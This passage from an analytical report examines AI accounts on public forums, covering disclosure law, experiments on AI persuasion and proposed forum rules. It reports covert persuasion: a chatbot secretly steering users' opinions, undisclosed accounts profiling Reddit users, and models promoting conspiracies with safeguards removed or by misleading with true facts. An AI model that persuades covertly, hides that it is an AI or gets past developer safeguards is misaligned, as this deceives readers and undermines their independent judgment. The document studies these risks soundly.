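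The committee also argued that disclosure rules are less burdensome than bans and that courts routinely uphold them. AB 410 would have let bots discuss anything as long as they identified themselves. But the appeal court decision the committee quotes to support its argument, *Citizens United v. Schneiderman* (2018), upheld a New York rule that made charities give officials the names of major donors. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a similar California rule because it was not narrowly tailored, so a disclosure rule can fail if it demands more than its purpose requires.

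A law like AB 410 has a better chance of surviving a constitutional challenge than one that requires names. It covered only autonomous accounts that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, and it required them to disclose only that they were automated. The government's interest in preventing that mistake does not depend on what the bot says. To address Lamo and Calo's concern about enforcement, legislators could require prosecutors to prove that an account is automated, rather than make an accused writer prove that she is human. It would still be hard to catch someone who carefully hides his use of a bot.

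### Four accounts under the two laws

Each account in the table comments on a zoning plan that a city council will decide on. The forum is public and has readers in both the EU and California. A commercial provider supplies the AI unless otherwise noted.

| Account | EU: people it talks to | EU: bystanders | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist's bot | The provider must design it to disclose that it is an AI and, under the guidelines, for whom it acts. A hobbyist who built it may be the provider. | A machine-readable mark, but no right to a visible label | No duty, because the plan involves no sale or election |
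| A lobby group's agent | The provider has the same duty. | The group must add a visible label, unless the text has had proper human review and someone holds editorial responsibility. | No duty. If the plan goes to a ballot, the group may not use a hidden bot to deceive voters about the content of its messages. |
| A researcher's covert bot | Probably no duty if the researcher developed the system solely for research; otherwise the provider's usual duty | Probably no duty on the same condition | No duty, for the same reason as the hobbyist |
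| A person posting AI drafts | No duty if the person properly reviews and sends each draft | A machine-readable mark if the person is acting privately; for professional use, also a visible label unless the review and responsibility conditions are met | No duty, because a person is doing the posting and the account is not a bot |

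## How far AI persuades the people it addresses and those who only read

Under the EU's rules, many bystanders see no label on an AI's comments. How much this matters depends partly on whether those comments change the minds of people who only read them. Many studies have measured AI persuasion, but mostly in private conversations between one person and one chatbot. Much less evidence comes from settings like a public thread.

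### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers typically ask participants to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 at the start and end of an experiment, as Gallegos and colleagues did when they tested labels. They randomly assign some participants to a treatment group, which talks to an AI that argues for the statement, and the rest to a control group, which doesn't. If the treatment group averages 58 at the end and the control group averages 50, the effect is 8 percentage points.

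Researchers need a control group because people's ratings change even when no one tries to persuade them. Some people think harder the second time they see a question, and others forget what they answered before. In the better experiments, the control group also chats with an AI, but about something unrelated, so that the groups differ only in whether the AI tried to persuade them.

An average effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points or that one person in ten moved by 80, so it does not show how many people changed their minds. But if the outcome is an action, such as signing a petition, an effect of 8 percentage points means that 8 more people in every 100 took it. Some researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary, to compare results from different scales.

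To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers have to survey both groups again weeks or months later. Otherwise, they have only measured opinions a few minutes after the argument ended.

### AI against expert human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. British participants discussed one of ten policy statements by text with an AI or human persuader, usually for about 15 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject.

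The strongest human persuaders were 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy statements, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for persuading people. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control, in points (95% interval) | AI's lead, in points |
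|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 (3.3–6.1) | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4–8.5) | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8–8.7) | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8–9.7) | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7–11.8) | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by about a point, which could have been chance.

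The AI's lead seems to depend on how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

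An AI participant on a forum may have no advantage over an excellent human debater, because comments there are often short and slow. But few residents debate that well, and even the restricted AI moved opinion about twice as far as the ordinary online workers did.

Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their agreement again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

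### From opinions to actions

People can agree with a cause without acting on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 points in the second, which tested new persuasion strategies.

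The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. The second experiment compared eight strategies. The one that concentrated on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but increased signing the least (16.2 points), while a strategy that combined all the others increased it the most (23.7 points). With so few combinations and strategies, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but they also found a plausible reason for the difference. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

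An agent on a town forum could therefore change few minds about the high street closure and still get many more of its supporters to write to the council. A study that measured only opinions would not detect this. However, participants in these experiments were paid to talk to the AI and did so for about seven minutes on average, whereas a resident can close the page after one sentence.

### Why AI persuades, and what it costs in accuracy

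*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on what makes AI persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues in total. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions, and used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess the models' claims.

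Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told just "Be as persuasive as you can". Some techniques that campaigners favour did worse than this basic instruction, including moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average, which is consistent with how little the Zurich accounts gained from profiling Reddit users.

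Larger models were more persuasive, but training mattered at least as much. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by generating at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and having a second model choose the one most likely to persuade. A principal who wants a persuasive agent therefore doesn't need the best model on the market, and can avoid any safeguards its developer built in.

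The models' claims were also less accurate in the most persuasive settings. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage they had tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

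Inaccurate claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model pushed to produce many facts also makes more errors, and that people do not notice them. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

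In a public thread, other people can check claims and object to them, which gives readers a protection they lack in a private chat. But if an agent posts dozens of claims about traffic, other participants will need far longer to check them than the agent took to write them. Bystanders who leave before anyone has checked the claims will see only the originals.

### Reading without replying

Results from conversations probably overstate the AI's influence on bystanders, who cannot ask it questions or raise objections. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much the conversation itself contributes by giving some participants in the 2025 experiments a 200-word message to read instead. With GPT-4o, conversation moved opinion 2.94 points more than the message did (41% more), and with GPT-4.5 it moved opinion 3.60 points more (52% more). The message alone therefore moved opinion by about 7 points,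 roughly two thirds as much as a conversation.

Reading an argument can therefore be enough to change opinions, at least among people who are paid to read it and answer the survey straight afterwards. But the argument was addressed to them. A bystander in a thread reads an argument meant for someone else, which may answer that person's objections rather than her own.

Other experiments with readers had similar results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search pages. Those who saw an AI summary reported opinions closer to its position than those who saw none. A summary at the top of a search page is more prominent than a comment in the middle of a thread, and readers may take it to be neutral.

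On the social network X, users can ask AI accounts such as Grok to check a claim, and the answer appears publicly in the thread, where bystanders see it too. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied these fact-checks in *@Grok Is This True?*. In the survey part of the study, reading such fact-checks meaningfully changed the accuracy of 1,592 Americans' beliefs. Because the participants read them in a survey, the result does not show how many X users notice the fact-checks or learn from them.

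### How AI help changes what readers think of the writer

AI can also influence readers through posts that people publish as their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI wrote another version from each writer's rating, notes or finished paragraph, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed the AI's text in only 23% of cases and preferred it to their own in 63%.

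Other people then rated both versions without knowing that an AI was involved. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. They also made writers seem more hopeful, less angry and much better educated. Most writers said they did not want to appear more extreme, but warning them of this tendency made them no more likely to edit or reject the text. Having the AI write several drafts and selecting the one closest to the writer's position reduced the exaggeration by 55%. Writers liked these drafts less, so developers have little commercial reason to offer them.

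In a separate test of persuasion, 7,996 new readers each rated five political proposals before and after reading a text for each one. Four of the texts were paragraphs about the proposals, and the fifth was on an irrelevant subject, such as lighthouses. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than the same writers' own paragraphs. The difference was 2.87 points where the AI had most changed readers' impressions of the writer, and there was no detectable difference where it had changed them least.

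Röttger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that distortion makes AI writing more persuasive. But their measure of distortion includes improvements in clarity and information, and the AI changed impressions most when the person's own writing was weak. Part of the 2.87 points may be due to competent paragraphs persuading better than poor ones. The 1.41 points may not represent typical AI help either, because the test used the 200 most distorted and the 200 least distorted pairs of paragraphs.

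By changing how writers come across, AI can mislead bystanders even if no single post persuades them. If many residents use AI to write about the high street, a reader may conclude that the town is more divided and more certain than it is.

### Comments in simulated and real threads

Experiments that imitate a discussion thread provide little evidence about persuasion. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into discussion groups of five and gave some groups AI tools for writing comments. The tools made comments longer, but two of the four led participants to rate others' comments as less informative and lower in quality. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. The AI had no account of its own, and no one was there only to read.

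*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that people's positions changed little overall in response to three comments from their peers, moving slightly towards the middle on average. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, found that people chatting with two AI agents were easier to persuade if they saw one agent accept the other's argument.

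The closest evidence from a real platform concerns comments written by people. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) showed Facebook posts from a racial justice organisation to about a million Americans, who did not know they were in an experiment. Participants saw the posts with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. The comments came from real Facebook users, and the researchers hid any new ones so that participants could not influence one another.

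Opposing comments raised the number of reactions, comments and shares by 43%, while supportive comments had no detectable effect on them. But few people responded at all. Readers had to open a post to read the comments, and only about 3 in 1,000 did. Many more people would presumably read them on a forum that displays comments in full.

The researchers could not measure what silent readers on Facebook thought, so they showed similar posts and comments to 3,868 people in a survey. The opposing comments moved attitudes away from the organisation's position by 0.12 standard deviations and reduced the share of people who donated to it by 5.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 73%. Supportive comments again had little effect. Democrats who read the opposing comments also thought progressive opinions were less common, so comments may influence readers partly by suggesting what other people believe.

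Two short comments by strangers can therefore affect readers who never reply. But the survey participants had agreed to look at the posts, and the comments were not written by an AI. No study appears to have measured whether AI comments in a real thread change the opinions of people who only read it.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Kalla and his co-authors Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski tested AI persuasion under more ordinary conditions than most experiments. They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people were randomly divided among three groups:

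- Stealth (1,422 people): for eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the user's existing opinion of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation.
- Control (1,106 people): the chatbot had no such instruction.
- Single conversation (632 people): the chatbot had no such instruction for eight weeks, but the final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

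In the final survey, which 2,566 people completed, the researchers measured opinions before and after the conversation. Neither the control group nor the single-conversation group had encountered deliberate persuasion before that conversation, so the researchers could combine them as the comparison for the stealth group.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
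| Change in support for a basic income of $1,500 a month, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| People compared | 2,566 | 1,406 |

The stealth effect is barely statistically significant, and the researchers detected no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment. They had planned another survey four weeks after the last one, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. Without that survey, nobody can tell whether the stealth effect or the larger effect lasted, and some or even most of the larger effect's 21 points may have disappeared within a month.

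The simplest explanation for the gap between the two methods is that many people in the stealth group never encountered the argument. The chatbot mentioned universal basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's service partway through to create more openings.

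But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If hearing it in passing had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36), five times the observed effect.

The arguments were probably also weaker. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named universal basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing may also have mattered, because the survey measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while someone in the stealth group might have last encountered the argument weeks before. The effect was larger, at 0.099 standard deviations, among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the survey. But the researchers made this comparison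 after seeing the results, and these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The chatbot also had to be restrained to avoid detection, and this only partly worked. Users in the stealth group were more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it.

An agent in a public thread would not face all these obstacles. If the thread is about the high street, the agent doesn't need to wait for an opening to mention it, and it can argue openly and at length. In these respects a thread is closer to laboratory conditions. But nobody has to finish reading the agent's post, and other residents may reply with points that weaken its argument.

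Persuasion also depends on the subject. The researchers chose universal basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it, whereas people who drive down a street every day may be harder to persuade about closing it. Their result is a good reason to doubt that laboratory effects would carry over in full to a forum, but it doesn't show how large the effects there would be.

### One poster and 5,000 silent readers

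Even a very small effect on each bystander could add up to more than a large effect on the person the AI addresses. The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate.

Suppose an agent replies to a resident who opposes closing the high street, and the reply has an 8% chance of changing her mind. The expected number of people persuaded is then 0.08. If 5,000 others read the reply without commenting and it changes the minds of 0.5% of them, it persuades 25 readers, about 300 times as many.

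The 8% is probably too high for most residents, because it is close to the 7.7 deltas per 100 comments that the Zurich accounts earned from posters who had asked for counter-arguments. The 5,000 readers are an assumption, but a site can at least count how often it displays a comment. Many AI replies have far fewer readers. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X and found that its replies typically reached only small audiences. With 50 readers, the same 0.5% would be 0.25 people, still about three times the expected effect on the poster. The effects would be equal at 16 readers.

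Nobody knows whether 0.5% is the true figure. If it were 0.05%, the reply would persuade 2.5 of the 5,000 readers. It could also be zero, or negative if the agent irritated more readers than it convinced. Nobody can get the figure by converting a laboratory result, because an average shift of half a point on a 100-point scale is not the same as 0.5% of people changing sides.

A platform could measure how far an agent's comments persuade a thread's readers by hiding them from a random half of those readers, then asking both halves for their opinions a week later. The platform would need the readers' consent to take part in research, which the Zurich team did not seek, but it would not have to tell them which comments it was hiding.

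## Whether AI participants should refrain from persuasion

Forums have to decide whether to let AIs try to persuade people, although nobody knows how many bystanders an AI's comments persuade. The ban on persuasion is the strictest of the three rules because it applies even to a labelled AI that posts once and argues honestly. To apply it, a moderator must be able to tell persuasion from information.

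### Informing, arguing, persuading and manipulating

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion has an open purpose and relies on facts and reasons that the listener can weigh and reject. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is one kind of manipulation. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) quotes a narrower definition that also requires manipulation to be covert. That definition would not cover an AI that openly frightened people into agreeing, so the broader one suits a forum better. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) acknowledges that many messages mix reasons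 with manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind hold that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. A moderator who accepts this can remove a manipulative post without showing that it changed anyone's mind. This is useful because, in the researchers' nine experiments with 10,101 people, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced participants.

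Informing means giving people facts they can use whichever side they take, while arguing means giving reasons for a conclusion. A person can argue without trying to persuade, for instance when a neighbour asks for the best case against her own view, but an unrequested argument is usually an attempt at rational persuasion.

Suppose a council wants to turn one lane of Mill Road into a bus lane, and an AI posts four comments about it:

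| Comment | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The plan removes 38 parking spaces. You can comment until 14 March." | Informing | Both sides can use these facts. |
| "Most people on Mill Road at rush hour are on buses, so faster buses would save more time than slower cars would lose." | Arguing | It gives a reason that readers can check and dispute. |
| "The council needs to hear from supporters. Write tonight and ask for the lane." | Persuading without argument | It openly urges people to act and gives no reason for the lane. |
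| "Three shops on Station Road closed in the year after it got a bus lane." | Manipulating, if the AI knows that all three had announced their closure before the lane was planned | It uses a true statement to suggest something false. |

The comment about the shops looks like information. If the AI did not know about the earlier announcements, it made a mistake that a resident can correct. The comment about parking spaces could also be part of a campaign, if the principal told the agent to post only facts that make the lane look bad. Whether a comment counts as information or persuasion depends on what the principal asked for and what the AI left out, and readers don't see either of these.

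Checking each fact does not solve this problem, because people can also be misled with true statements, a practice known as paltering. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for conspiracy theories. In three of their experiments, belief in the theory still rose by 5 to 12 points on a 100-point scale in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate.

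### The argument for abstention

The case for a complete ban has four premises and a principle that connects them to the conclusion:

1. AI can persuade many people at little cost.
2. An AI has no stake in the outcome, and nobody can hold it to account.
3. The views that AIs express come from a few developers.
4. Readers cannot match the effort an AI puts into an argument.
5. A participant like this should not try to change people's minds about a decision they will have to live with.
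6. Therefore AI participants should not persuade.

The premise about cost and scale is well supported for private conversations but less so for public threads. Low cost is not a fault in itself, since cheap printing let more people argue about politics. AI's reach would be welcome if it moved people mainly towards the truth. Costello and colleagues tested this with 1,092 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed. When the AI argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions. Whether AI moves people towards the truth or away from it therefore seems to depend on who writes its instructions.

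A speaker with nothing to lose has less reason to be careful, but an AI's principal may have a lot at stake. The premise that AI participants have no stake is therefore fully true only of an AI that nobody answers for, or whose principal is hidden or lives far away.

The premise about developers is also weaker for agents with a principal. If someone tells an agent to support the bus lane, the view comes from that person. An agent that chooses its own position gets it from its training, so agents in a thousand towns may lean the same way because they run on the same model. AI comments do tend to resemble one another. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) had GPT-5.2 continue 120 Reddit threads and measured how similar the comments were in meaning. The average similarity score was 0.54 for the AI comments and 0.23 for the human ones. It was 0.32 on Moltbook,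 a social network where agents built on various models talk to one another. These scores don't show which side the comments favour.

Developers also influence what a principal can get an agent to say. Costello and colleagues gave four models the same instruction to promote a conspiracy theory. Belief rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 14.0 points with GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory. Few people will object to that refusal, but a developer could also make its model a better advocate for one side of an ordinary political dispute, and residents could not easily notice.

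Checking an AI's claims takes effort. In the first three experiments by Costello and colleagues, the AI made about 35 claims per conversation, and about a dozen were concrete, checkable claims about the conspiracy theory being discussed. In the experiment without safeguards, 26.5% of the claims supporting the theory were false, yet participants found the AI arguing for it more informative than the one arguing against it. Residents could ask their own chatbot to check an agent's claims, which would save time but leave them relying on another AI. Limiting the length and number of posts would also help, without banning persuasion.

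The argument for refraining from persuasion is strongest against an agent that nobody has asked to speak and that represents nobody's view. All four premises apply to such an agent, and no resident's view goes unexpressed if it abstains. The argument is much weaker against an agent that posts one comment for a bus passenger who will take responsibility for the comment.

### Objections to a complete ban

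In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, telling a model to supply facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other strategy tested. A rule against posts that change minds would therefore ban many of the most informative ones. The rule has to apply to the aim of a post, which moderators usually cannot see.

Silence can also favour a side. Suppose the council tells drivers in a leaflet that the bus lane will delay them by one minute, when the estimate in its own study is four. If the rule stops an AI from pointing this out, the council benefits from the error. But the AI could report both figures without telling anyone to oppose the lane. The objection is therefore decisive against a rule that makes AIs withhold inconvenient facts, but much weaker against one that stops them from campaigning.

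The people AI agents represent have a right to advocate, and some, such as a resident who cannot leave her home, may need an agent to exercise that right. A right to speak does not include a right to use every means of speaking. Towns restrict loudspeakers, for example, but they mostly limit the volume and hours of use, and people may still campaign through them. This comparison supports limiting how much AI agents contribute more than it supports banning them from persuasion.

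The remaining objection is that some persuasion benefits people, and the best evidence for this comes from conversations with people who believe conspiracy theories.

### Conversations with conspiracy believers

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it by answering that evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds, lasting about eight minutes in total, their belief had fallen by 16.8 points more than that of a control group who discussed something else. In a second experiment the difference was 12.3 points. Two months later, belief among participants in the first experiment had not rebounded significantly.

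These are the figures as first published. By June 2026 the journal *Science* had issued an expression of concern about the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September they released corrected data covering 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. Belief still falls by about 20% on average, and the fall still lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

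*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that the method also reduced belief in theories about events that were still unfolding, such as the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when the AI had no large body of corrective evidence to draw on. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that it works on some of the oldest conspiracy theories too. Boissin and colleagues measured a smaller effect on other poorly founded beliefs, such as pseudoscience, with a fall of about 5 points compared with 10 for conspiracy theories.

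A forum that bans all AI persuasion gives up this benefit. But the participants in these studies had agreed to a conversation, and the AI was correcting factual errors. Residents deciding on the bus lane must also judge how much it is fair to delay drivers for the sake of bus passengers, and the studies don't show that an AI should tell them what is fair.

Later experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest a way to keep most of the benefit. When they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it still reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.0 points when arguing against them, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for them. This protects readers only if the principal or the developer gives the instruction. After an AI had promoted a theory, a second conversation correcting its false claims brought belief below its starting level. Bystanders who leave a thread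 early would miss such a correction.

Costello and colleagues also asked 1,272 people to write a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to an AI. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who said they would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the AI was supposed to promote the theory, that share rose by at most 8.8 points across the four models, and no increase was statistically significant. If people behave the same way on a real forum, they may pass on corrections from AI more often than false beliefs they pick up from it.

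### An AI that argued under YouTube videos

Logé and Ghori (2025), in *Truth Sleuth & Trend Bender*, tried corrective persuasion in public on people who had not asked for it. They built an AI system that checked claims in YouTube videos and wrote critical comments. Some of the videos promoted dubious diet advice, and others came from the "manosphere", a group of online communities that promote misogyny. The system's account profile described it as "An AI Sleuth agent".

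YouTube removed many of the first comments, probably because they contained links or because the AI had identified itself. Logé and Ghori then left out the links and waited several hours between posts. More comments got through, but without the sources readers could have used to check them.

Logé and Ghori report results for AI comments under 12 videos. Three comments were removed, four drew no reaction, and five attracted likes or replies. One became the most-liked comment under a video claiming that avocados can turn poisonous. Some users agreed with the AI and others argued back. One replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and did not engage further. Logé and Ghori think the AI's openness about being an AI probably put some people off.

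The trial shows that an openly artificial account can start an argument in a hostile setting. It does not show that such an account can persuade people, because it had no control group and did not measure anyone's opinion. In a separate test on 105 claims, the fact-checker was right in 93% of the cases where it reached a verdict, so an account posting hundreds of corrections would also spread some errors.

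The account also disclosed less than it seemed to. Viewers could learn that they were arguing with an AI, but not whose AI it was. The account was named SU Sleuth, and Logé and Ghori write that "SU" secretly stood for Stanford University.

### Useful contributions that do not persuade

An AI can take part in a discussion without trying to persuade anyone. In November 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues had 221 American students discuss Thanksgiving memories and traditions in nine online threads over four days. Three threads had only human participants. In the others, one of four AI agents had a chance to reply after every two human comments. The agents' posts were unlabeled, but all the students knew beforehand that AI might take part.

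| | No AI | Generic agents | Agents with invented personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students whose posts got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Students who posted again | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Similarity of students' posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Fewer students went unanswered, mainly because the AI answered them. Students were no more likely to post again, and they replied to one another less in the threads with generic agents. More interestingly, the students' own posts became more varied. Students in the threads with generic agents also felt more heard (5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in the threads without AI).

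The generic agents did this largely by asking questions, which appeared in 68% of their posts. When one student said the family dog had eaten the holiday meal, an agent asked whether there was enough left to salvage dinner, and the student returned to continue the story. On a town forum, an agent could ask a bus passenger which journeys take longest. But there were only three threads of each kind, and people have little to disagree about in a Thanksgiving discussion. In a dispute, an agent's choice of questions could favour one side.

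### Five narrower rules

A forum can limit how an AI persuades without banning persuasion altogether.

A rule could let an AI argue only when someone asks. The person who asks has agreed to hear a case, although bystanders have not. This rule would have kept the AI off the YouTube videos, but it would allow a labelled AI on r/changemyview, where every poster invites counter-arguments, if the moderators permitted bots. The rule should apply only to arguing, because a ban on all unrequested posts would also have stopped the agents that answered neglected students.

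A forum could also require an AI to give both sides. The best evidence for this comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), in which 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time.

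| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two AIs debating | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The single adviser strongly influenced judges, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched in 75% of sessions when the adviser argued for the right one, and judges who started with the right answer kept it in only 49% when the adviser argued against it. Debate had a clear advantage among judges with mainstream views, but its advantage among sceptics was not statistically significant.

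An honest adviser would be wrong less often than the one in the experiment, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit of debate over ordinary advice. A single AI that lists both sides may also do worse than two opponents, because nobody attacks its weaker claims. Some questions, such as how many parking spaces the plan removes, have only one defensible answer, and an AI should not have to present a second side on them.

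Honest principals would lose very little under a rule against invented identities. Ballot and colleagues found that an AI gained influence by posing as a human, but any such gain comes from deception. Boissin and colleagues saw no gain from presenting an AI as an expert. In the Thanksgiving threads, agents with personas used "I" or "my" in 94% of their posts, but they did not make the students' posts any more varied than generic agents did. They may have encouraged students to talk to one another more, which is the one benefit a forum might lose under the rule.

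A forum could also forbid an AI to tailor its arguments to personal traits. The AI could still respond to what a resident has written, but it could not guess her age or politics and adjust its arguments accordingly. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, compared the two kinds of tailoring in experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. An AI that tailored its arguments to people's values reduced their belief no more than one that tailored its information to their claims. Profiling also added little in the Zurich experiment, so an honest advocate would lose very little persuasive power under this rule.

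Finally, a forum could let an AI argue only on behalf of a named principal. This responds most directly to the complaint that an AI has no stake and answers to nobody. An AI without a principal who holds the view could still supply facts and ask questions, but could not take sides. If the principal is a private individual, it should be enough for the moderators to know the name. The rule would not prevent a rich principal from posting far more than anyone else.

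### What a moderator can check

Moderators usually have only the text of a thread to go on, which makes some of these rules much easier to enforce than others:

| Rule | What the text shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion at all | Open appeals and explicit arguments | The aim behind a one-sided choice of facts |
| Argue only when asked | Whether anyone in the thread asked | Whether the person who asked works for the principal |
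| Give both sides | Whether both sides appear | Whether the AI left out one side's best argument, unless the moderator knows the subject |
| Invent no identity | A labelled AI's claim to have a job or a childhood | Whether an unlabelled account is an AI |
| Do not tailor to personal traits | Very little, unless a reply mentions the trait | Whether the AI profiled the reader |
| Argue only for a named principal | Whether the post gives a name | Whether the name is genuine and the principal holds the view |

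For accounts labelled as AI, a moderator can enforce the rule against invented identities just by reading the posts, and can usually enforce the rule about arguing only when asked in the same way. Enforcing the rule on presenting both sides takes some knowledge of the subject. Checking a principal's name requires registration, and detecting profiling requires access to the agent's instructions and the data it used. A volunteer moderator could ask the principal for these after a complaint, but could not tell whether the principal had handed over everything.

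## Limits on how much AI participants may post

A volume cap is easier to apply than a ban on persuasion because a moderator can count an AI's posts without knowing why it made them. This holds only if the forum counts the right thing, which could be posts, accounts or principals, depending on the harm it wants to prevent.

### Three harms of volume

Crowding out occurs when human posts go unread because AI posts take up the page or the reader's time. If AI wrote half of a thread, a resident who reads twenty posts will read only about ten from neighbours. Labelling AI posts doesn't save her time unless the forum also lets her hide them, though some readers may skip them anyway. Grok's replies on X attract fewer likes, reposts and replies than people's replies in the same threads, according to *@GrokSet* (2026). But AI posts still push other posts down the page even when readers ignore them.

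AI can also draw replies away from people. In the Thanksgiving threads run by Chakraborty and colleagues, the agents wrote about a third of the posts. When the agents were generic, nearly half of the students' replies went to an AI. Students still posted as often, averaging 2.0 comments each without AI, 2.0 with generic agents and 2.2 with agents that had personas.

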